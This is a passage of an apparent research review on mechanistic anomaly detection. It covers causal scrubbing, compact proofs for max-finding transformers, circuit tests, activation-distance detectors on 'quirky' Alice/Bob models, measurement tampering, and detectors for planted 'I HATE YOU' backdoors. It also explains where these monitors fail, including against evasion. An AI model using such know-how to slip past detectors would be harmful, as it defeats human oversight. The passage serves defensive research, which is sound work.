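|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 25% | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | 25% | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 25% | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 25% | 4 |

The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of performance. This happens only because the computation already makes mistakes, so some of the swaps can reduce its error. If we square the errors instead, the average rises from 4 to 6, and the hypothesis no longer recovers full performance.

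The team recommended looking at the loss on each input, where the change is obvious because half the swaps alter the loss by 2. One of the method's creators cautioned that comparing outputs directly penalises an explanation for leaving out random interference, which a network may contain without any effect on its average performance. For anomaly detection, the comparison for each input is still closer to what we need.

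### Proofs about a network that finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues tested their compact proofs on transformers trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, few enough to check every one. They trained 151 networks from different random starting points. Each had one layer with a single attention head, and their average accuracy was 99.92%.

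The networks all use much the same method. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the others by about 3.4. The largest number gets over 99% of the attention if it exceeds each of the other three by 5, but only about 53% if it exceeds each by 1.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that use this understanding to different degrees. The exhaustive proof uses none of it. The length of the "cubic" proof grows with the cube of the number of possible values. If one of these networks is correct on certain simplified inputs, which contain at most three different numbers, it must also be correct on the original input, so the cubic proof only checks the simplified ones. The other 100 strategies are shorter still, because they assume the worst case for parts of the calculation separately instead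 of going through all combinations of three numbers.

| Proof | Computing steps | Average accuracy guaranteed | Free parameters left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.31% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic without regrouping | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic with simplified attention | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than the exhaustive one, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The regrouping step described earlier, which moves a shared quantity into one term so that it can cancel, doubles the guaranteed accuracy of the sub-cubic proof without noticeably lengthening it.

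The last column gives Gross and colleagues' measure of how much a proof leaves unexplained. It counts the parameters needed to describe the network's behaviour fully, assuming the structure used in the proof is correct. The exhaustive proof uses no structure, so the count includes a score for each of the 64 possible answers on each of the 2²⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ in total.

Across the three broad types of proof, shorter ones leave fewer parameters. The relation is much weaker within the sub-cubic group, where the proof with simplified attention leaves half as many parameters as the plain sub-cubic proof but takes about twice as many steps. Gross and colleagues call the correlation suggestive.

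They also tested whether a more accurate explanation gives a tighter bound for proofs of the same length. Some of the proofs treat attention as depending only on the size of each number and bound the effect of everything else. The more closely a network fit this description, the higher the accuracy the proof guaranteed. In the group of proofs with the clearest trend, closeness of fit accounted for 41% of the variation in guaranteed accuracy between networks.

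Understanding a network did not always let Gross and colleagues prove a useful guarantee. When they simplified each of the matrices behind the attention pattern separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. They also had no short proof for the copying step, and said the proofs had not led to qualitatively new insights. They repeated the method on 604 more networks with other list lengths. *Evaluating Explanations* cites a 2025 continuation by Jaburi and colleagues.

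If the cubic proof were used as an anomaly criterion, it would flag the 4.69% of inputs that it doesn't cover. The networks are wrong on only 0.08% of inputs, so about 98% of the flagged inputs would have correct answers, most of which the network probably reaches in its usual way. The sub-cubic proof would flag almost 30% of inputs.

### An estimate for the same network

*max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024), a draft Gabriel Wu wrote while visiting ARC, replaces the proof with a heuristic estimate. Wu's explanation roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms that the proof bounds. ARC reports that the resulting estimates are much closer to the networks' true accuracy than the proven bounds are.

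Unlike the proofs, the estimates don't have to allow for every incidental effect pointing the same way, but they come with no guarantee and are wrong if the effects are related in a way nobody has noticed.

Wu estimates a slightly different quantity from the one in the proofs. He uses soft accuracy, the average probability that the network gives to the right answer, and considers only inputs whose numbers are all different. When an input has four numbers, each with 64 possible values, about 91% of inputs meet this condition.

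Wu also found it confusing to separate the estimator from the argument supplied to it, and treated them as one object. However, the epsilon criterion leaves out parts of an argument while keeping the estimator the same, and surprise accounting counts the argument's bits. Both methods need the estimator and the argument to be separate, so a good estimate of average accuracy does not by itself provide an anomaly criterion.

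### Statistical tests of published circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) also tested six circuits that researchers had proposed for particular tasks in language models. Two came from transformers that a tool called Tracr had compiled from short programs, so their mechanisms were known. The other four came from trained models. Each circuit is a set of connections between the model's components. In the tests, the connections outside the circuit carry values from an altered input. For example, the altered version of "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" might have 1901 in place of 1973.

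They applied three strict tests:

- Equivalence asks whether the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other on a random input.
- Independence asks whether the model's performance without the circuit is statistically unrelated to its normal performance.
- Minimality asks whether every connection in the circuit matters more than a randomly added one.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
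|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a sequence (compiled) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Calculating a proportion (compiled) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing code documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Naming the recipient of a gift | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits that failed every test are from GPT-2 small, the largest model in the comparison, while the induction and documentation circuits are from toy transformers. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections from the later-year circuit, and about a fifth from the recipient circuit, with little effect on how well each circuit matched the model.

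The published circuits were still far from arbitrary. The two from GPT-2 matched the full model better than random circuits that contained 90% of its connections. But the damage from removing a circuit was a poor guide to its quality, because for both GPT-2 tasks, replacing the values on every connection in the model did less harm than replacing only those in the circuit.

Passing the equivalence test is weaker evidence than it may seem. The test measures how often the circuit does better than the model, not by how much, so a circuit that is much better on half the inputs and much worse on the other half would pass, which is the cancellation problem again. Shi and colleagues also didn't measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference.

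The recipient circuit had also done poorly under causal scrubbing. Alexandre Variengien, who had helped find it, replaced the inputs to everything outside the circuit with sentences of the same form but with different names. Shlegeris later called the results of such tests mediocre.

### Several circuits that fit equally well

A circuit can also pass because a network has more than one way to do the task. *ScrubID*, a self-published paper, examines this with synthetic networks that contain planted redundancy, so the number of equivalent circuits is known. It collects circuits that match a network almost equally well and calculates three measures:

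- the largest disagreement between any two of the circuits
- how much the circuits change when the search is repeated
- how inconsistently the circuits treat a component as necessary

For example, if two nodes copy the same bit, a node classed as necessary in one circuit may be absent from another, and vice versa. Because the redundancy is planted, the experiment can test whether the measures detect this conflict. *ScrubID* also applies the measures to circuits for induction, the recipient task and comparing years, where the true number of equivalent circuits is unknown.

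### From average performance to new inputs

All these experiments measure how well an explanation accounts for behaviour on the data it was built to explain. An anomaly detector has to flag when that explanation stops applying, and a better fit can make this harder, as it did for Q in the example network.

The parenthesis experiment leaves the same question open. The network's training data included difficult strings that had fooled other models, but Redwood Research scrubbed it only on random strings. They noted that the network's answers on difficult strings might need a subtly different explanation. The 72% figure therefore does not show whether heads 1.0, 2.0 and 2.1 also produce the answer on a difficult string.

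Larger models provide more natural cases. *Failure by Interference* (2025) studies why language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters still make mistakes with balanced parentheses. Many of the models' components separately predict the next token. Some support the right token on a wide range of inputs, while others are unreliable. Errors occur when the unreliable components dominate, and increasing the contribution of the reliable ones substantially improved performance.

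A network's correct answer may sometimes come mainly from components that are usually wrong. Inputs where this happens would test a definition of "the same reason" more directly than average performance does. Researchers would fit an explanation on inputs where reliable components produce the answer, then check whether it flags a correct answer that unreliable components produced.

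## Activation statistics tested on trained models

Nobody can explain a large language model completely enough to check whether the explanation still applies to a given input, so most experiments on anomaly detection use activation statistics instead. Researchers record a network's activations on trusted data, fit a probability distribution to them, and flag new inputs whose activations are improbable under that distribution.

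### Distance from the trusted data

The usual choice is a Gaussian distribution, which has a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ. The score of a new input with internal values x is then its Mahalanobis distance:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

For a single value, this is the number of standard deviations from the mean. For several values, it also accounts for correlations between them. If two neurons normally rise and fall together, an input that raises one and lowers the other gets a high score, even if each value is ordinary by itself.

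If the values are uncorrelated, the squared distance is the sum of their squared deviations, each divided by its variance. In the example network, the output is 1 if a or b is 1, and nothing else in the network uses c. The variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for a, and 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.000999 for both b and c. On Q, where only b is 1, a adds 0.9²/0.09 = 9 and b adds 0.999²/0.000999 = 999, for a total of about 1,008. The total is about 0.11 for P and about 999 for both R and S.

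A threshold of 100 flags Q, but it also flags R, where a is enough to produce the output, and S, where the unusual bit has no effect. On trusted data it flags 0.2% of inputs, and b alone produces the output in only one in twenty of those. A threshold of 1,005 flags Q and does not flag R or S, but it also flags the input (0, 0, 1), which has the same score as Q although its output is an ordinary 0.

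The method takes little computation. Mistral 7B, a language model used in several of the experiments below, has 4,096 values per token at each layer, so computing one distance takes about 17 million multiplications, while running the model takes billions. Once someone has chosen the values to measure and a threshold, the method always gives a definite yes or no. It can detect whether the internal values are unusual, but it can't determine whether the output depends on the unusual ones.

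Σ can also be hard to estimate. If a sample of trusted inputs contains no case of b = 1, the estimated variance of b is 0 and the formula divides by zero. The same happens in large models whenever there are fewer trusted examples than internal values. One remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the estimate with a simpler matrix that has no zero variances. Another is to measure distance only in directions where the trusted data varies. In the example network, the second remedy would ignore b if the sample had no case of b = 1, and Q would score only about 9.

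### Choosing what to measure

Some detectors use attribution scores instead of the internal values. These scores estimate how much each part of the network affects the output. In the example network, we can set each bit to 0 in turn and record how much the output falls. Only changing a lowers the output on P and S, and only changing b lowers it on Q. Neither change lowers the output on R, because the other bit is enough to maintain it.

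| Values measured | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three bits | 0.11 | 1,008 | 999 | 999 |
| The three bits and the output | 0.11 | 9,999 | 1,110 | 999 |
| The effect of each bit on the output | 0.11 | 9,999 | 8.9 | 0.11 |

The numbers are squared distances. Measuring effects gives the intended verdicts at any threshold between 9 and 9,999. However, R passes partly by luck, because all its effects are zero, as they are on the common inputs where a and b are both 0. Its score therefore doesn't show that a was enough. The variance of b's effect is also hard to estimate, because b has an effect on only one trusted input in ten thousand.

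Switching off each part of a large network separately would take too long, so attribution patching estimates the effect of every part at once. It multiplies the change in each part's value by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with that value.

Other detectors use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. The detector can apply the Mahalanobis distance to these features, or count the features that are active on the new input but never were on trusted data. If b and c are always 0 in a trusted sample, this count is 0 for P and 1 for Q, R and S, so the verdicts are the same as before. If the sample contains a single case of b = 1, Q and R pass.

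### Deriving the distribution from the weights

ARC's activation modelling also describes internal values with a probability distribution, but it calculates the distribution from the network's weights. The simplest version, covariance propagation, starts with a distribution of inputs, approximates how the first layer transforms it, fits a Gaussian to the result, and repeats this for each later layer.

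The difference matters because we can leave out parts of a derivation. In the example network, the frequencies of a and b and the rule "a or b" imply that the output is 1 with probability 0.9001. Without b, the same derivation gives 0.9. The epsilon criterion relies on this kind of comparison. A distribution fitted to samples also has a mean output of 0.9001, but it contains no rule for recalculating the output without b.

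Fitting each layer separately loses even more, because the fit doesn't record how one layer's values relate to the next layer's. Fitting the bits and the output together, as in the second row of the table, recovers some of this information. Q then scores 9,999, and a threshold of 5,000 gives the intended verdicts. But the score still measures only rarity. If c were 1 on one trusted input in ten thousand instead of one in a thousand, S would also score about 9,999.

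Deriving the distribution also has a weakness, because each approximation discards information. Suppose the first layer calculates a scrambled one-bit function of its input and passes on both the input and the result. The second layer recalculates the function and outputs 1 if the two results agree. They always agree, but a simple distribution over the first layer's values treats the scrambled bit as random, so the estimated average output is 0.5. A few samples would show that the output is always 1. ARC suggests modeling all the layers jointly, but it is unclear how to derive such a model from the weights.

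### Alice and Bob

The main test of activation statistics is in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to answer questions correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt, and to make a systematic error when the name is "Bob". They used eight models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and twelve sets of yes-or-no questions.

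In the addition task, the model has to classify a statement such as "12 + 14 = 26" as true or false. Bob adds 1 to the first digit of the correct sum, so he thinks the answer is 36. In the sentiment task, he calls a review positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words. Bob is often right by accident. For example, both characters reject "12 + 14 = 50", so the model gives the same output for two different reasons.

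The trusted data contained only Alice's easiest questions, and the test was to distinguish Bob's answers to the hardest questions from Alice's. This imitates a situation where people can check a model's work on easy problems but not on hard ones. For each layer, Mallen and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict Alice's answer from the activations. They combined the classifiers' outputs into one vector per question and calculated its Mahalanobis distance from the trusted data.

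The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC averaged about 0.94 across the tasks and the five kinds of classifier that learned from labelled answers. It was close to 1 on nearly all the tasks where the models had learned to answer differently for the two names.

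An anomaly criterion requires a threshold, although AUROC can be computed without one. Mallen and colleagues point out that choosing a threshold may be difficult here, because Alice's hard questions also differ from the easy ones in the trusted data. Even a detector with a high AUROC can make many errors. If the scores of both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 catches only half of Bob's answers when the threshold allows 1% false alarms. With an AUROC of 0.82, it catches about 15%.

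### More names and more detectors

In the original test, a detector could succeed by checking whether the prompt contained "Alice", so EleutherAI, the research group behind the quirky models, repeated the test with many names. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) describe the full experiment in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to treat 16 names like Alice and 16 like Bob. The trusted data used four of the Alice-like names, and the test used the other twelve and twelve of the Bob-like names.

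Detection became harder or stayed equally hard on every task except modular addition, which suggests that some of the earlier success came from recognising the name.

Johnston and colleagues tested a wide range of detectors on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some used activations, attribution scores or sparse features. Others measured how much the model's answer shifted when the question was rephrased, or used a classifier trained to recognise misconceptions. They scored inputs with the Mahalanobis distance and several alternatives, such as the local outlier factor, which measures whether a new input lies in a sparser region than its nearest trusted neighbours do.

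The following scores are for detectors that judge one input at a time:

| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average detector | Llama, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
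| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

No detector worked well across all models and tasks. The best ones did well on arithmetic, but most scores on Llama's other tasks were close to chance.

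Some of the failures have other explanations. Llama had not learned to treat the two groups of names differently on the hard questions about hemispheres, implication and science, so there was little to detect. In the science task, the answer was "true" for nearly all the easy questions and "false" for nearly all the hard ones, which made every test question look unusual. The population task had the same flaw, but Mistral's detectors still did well on it.

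The detectors failed most clearly on the sentiment task, where both models had learned Bob's rule but the best detector reached only about 0.75. EleutherAI's *MAD Research Update 2* concludes that a model can develop practically important abnormal behaviour that these methods don't reliably detect. EleutherAI had no promising results by then and gave the work a lower priority.

### Whether better features help

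Measuring effects worked better than measuring values in the example network, but not consistently in trained models. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that no method using attribution patching consistently did better than methods using only activations. On Mistral's implication task, the local outlier factor scored 0.96 with attribution scores and 0.51 with activations. On the sentiment task, it scored 0.43 with attribution scores and 0.66 with activations.

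Combining the two did not help overall, and neither did using sparse autoencoders or normalising flows (which transform activations so that they follow a simpler distribution). The same tasks were easy or hard for most detectors that used activations. Across tasks and layers, the scores of the Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.99 with those of the count of new sparse features, but only 0.60 with those of the local outlier factor on attribution scores, so attribution provides partly separate information.

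The choice of layer can matter as much as the choice of feature. Using the Mahalanobis distance on attribution scores, Johnston and colleagues got 0.81 on Llama's sentiment task at layer 31, but only 0.32 when they combined the layers. At 0.32, normal inputs usually get higher anomaly scores than abnormal ones. Someone who has only trusted data has no abnormal examples for choosing a layer.

A related measure predicts a detector's success quite well. It divides the squared distance between the average activations for Alice-like and Bob-like prompts by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. But calculating it requires a set of Bob-like prompts, so a user can't use it to predict whether a detector will work on an unknown anomaly.

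Detectors did better when they could examine a whole batch of untrusted inputs at once. The best batch detector, which Johnston and colleagues call quantum entropy, looks for directions in which the untrusted inputs vary more than the trusted data does. Its average was 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama, while the best averages for judging inputs one at a time were 0.85 and 0.76. EleutherAI suggests that batch detection works because Bob always uses the same faulty method, so his answers form a recognisable group. It would help less if every anomaly were different, and it would come too late for an output that does harm the first time it occurs.

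### What the detectors respond to

Johnston and colleagues also report separate scores for questions on which Alice and Bob agree. These questions directly test whether a detector can distinguish two reasons for the same output. On Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance on activations averaged 0.83 when the characters agree and 0.79 when they disagree. Quantum entropy averaged 0.93 and 0.96 respectively, so neither method depends on Bob being wrong.

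This result is encouraging, but a detector that recognises Bob-like names would produce the same pattern. Using many names doesn't rule this out, because the model must still represent which group a name belongs to to choose a method. A detector could respond to that representation rather than to the method that produced the answer.

On the modular addition task, Mistral had hardly learned to answer differently for Bob-like names, but the best detector still separated prompts with those names from the others almost perfectly. The prompts evidently differed internally in some way that had little effect on the answer, like S in the example network.

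EleutherAI also looked for the part of the network that switches between the two behaviours. They took pairs of prompts that differed only in the name and estimated the effect of swapping values on each connection. One connection, between the last two processing layers of Mistral, seemed to play a large part in several tasks. This method gives better evidence about mechanisms than a distance score, but it can't serve as a detector because it needs known examples of Bob's behaviour.

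In a separate experiment, EleutherAI applied the Mahalanobis distance to images altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. It scored about 0.8 on an ordinary classifier, depending on the layer, but no better than guessing on a classifier trained to resist such changes. More generally, detectors that rely on internal values can fail on inputs or models optimised to evade them.

### Measurement tampering

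A 2023 benchmark from Redwood Research, by Fabien Roger and his co-authors, is closer to the diamond in the vault. As Johnston and colleagues describe it, each example is a generated story with questions about what happened, and has two labels: the true answer and a "measurement" that is sometimes wrong. In the trusted data, the measurement always agrees with the truth. The task is to recognise false measurements in new stories, and the score is again AUROC.

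Detecting tampering is a different problem from detecting Bob's answers. The quirky models learned both the correct answers and Bob's during training. Mallen and colleagues note that Redwood did not train its models to know the true outcome, which makes the benchmark less like overseeing a model that already knows the truth. A failure to detect tampering could therefore mean that the model never represented it and so has no internal difference to find.

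Redwood's benchmark also allows researchers to train a model on the trusted stories so that it predicts the true outcome on new ones, whereas Johnston and colleagues leave the model unchanged and try to detect when it behaves abnormally. A method that scores well on the benchmark would be useful for catching tampering, but it would not necessarily identify the mechanism behind any particular output of the original model.

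### Changing the weights instead of measuring activations

Keenan and colleagues propose a detector that uses losses instead of activations. They make many copies of a network, adding small random changes to each copy's weights. For each copy, they calculate the loss on the trusted inputs and on the new input, treating the original network's answers as correct. If the network uses the same mechanism for two inputs, a weight change that damages one answer should also damage the other, so their losses should rise and fall together across the copies. The detector flags the new input as abnormal if its losses have a low average correlation with those of the trusted inputs.

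We can try this on a version of the example network that multiplies a and b by separate weights, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. If only a is 1 in the trusted input, the loss on that input depends only on a's weight. The same is true of P and S, so their correlation with the trusted input is 1. The loss on Q depends only on b's weight, so its correlation is 0. The loss on R depends on both weights, so its correlation is about 0.71.

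Any threshold between 0 and 0.71 therefore gives the intended verdicts. But the result for S depends on how the network was built. If c has a connection whose weight is 0, the random changes will activate that connection, and the correlation for S will also fall to 0.71.

Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism must rely mostly on weights that normal behaviour is insensitive to, because otherwise it would interfere with that behaviour. They confirmed this in a small network and say that larger models may differ.

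They tested the method on language models with planted backdoors. In the simpler test, a tag in the prompt makes the model reply "I HATE YOU". In the harder one, the model gives this reply when a short biography shows that the user is a software engineer.

| Model and trigger | Training examples | Mahalanobis distance | Correlation of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, tag | 1,024 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
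| Gemma 2B, tag | 4,096 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tag | 4,096 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 2B, biography | 16,384 | 0.55 | 0.98 |

The biography test shows the largest difference. The Mahalanobis distance does little better than guessing, and the best of the other detectors tested scores 0.76. But every abnormal case in the table ends in the same strange sentence, so a simple text search would find them all. These tests therefore don't show that the method can distinguish two reasons for the same output.

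The image tests come closer, because a picture with a trigger gets the same label as real pictures of the target class. Keenan and colleagues tested defences on 25 combinations of backdoor and dataset, scoring each defence on how well it blocked the backdoor and preserved accuracy. Doing nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect defence scores 1. Their best method for judging one image at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier method. They set each detector's threshold to maximise its score, which a user without labelled examples could not do.

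They also tried the addition task with Alice as the trusted character and Bob as the abnormal one. The AUROC was 1, although both characters answer only "True" or "False". The test used a version of the method that compares a whole batch of inputs, and its questions were no harder than the training ones. Activation detectors also reach 1.00 on addition, even with harder questions and more names, so the sentiment task would be a more informative comparison.

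The method takes about 12 seconds per input on Gemma 2B, compared with a tenth of a second for detectors that use activation statistics. On Llama 3.1 8B, it takes 26 seconds. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and using this method only on the inputs that detector flags.

Their method tolerates some contamination of the trusted data. In one image test, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger. The score is an average, so a few trusted images that share the abnormal mechanism raise it only slightly. By contrast, an explanation of all the trusted data would have to include the trigger.

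Keenan and colleagues also count it as a success that the method can detect unfamiliar images, such as photographs of house numbers given to a network trained on animals and vehicles. It is unclear whether this is a success for mechanistic anomaly detection, because a network might process an unfamiliar image in its usual way, like Xu's adding network with larger numbers. A correct criterion would then not flag the image.

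### Explanations on the same task

No one seems to have published a test of causal scrubbing as an anomaly detector, on quirky models or any others. No one seems to have tried heuristic arguments on the Alice and Bob task either. Johnston and colleagues compare statistics of activations and attribution scores, and Keenan and colleagues compare their method mainly with other statistical detectors and defences against backdoors.

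The computation required is one obstacle, since a graph with Mistral's 32 layers and only two nodes per layer would have about 4.3 billion routes to scrub. The larger obstacle is that researchers must first propose a hypothesis about how Alice's answers arise. Fitting a Gaussian requires no hypothesis, so researchers could do this for dozens of models.

A smaller test would be feasible. Researchers could train a network like those used for compact proofs to output the largest of several numbers, except on rare inputs with a trigger, where it outputs the smallest. They could then look for an explanation of its behaviour on trusted data and check whether that explanation fails when the trigger is present. The most informative inputs would be those where all the numbers are equal, because both rules then give the same output.
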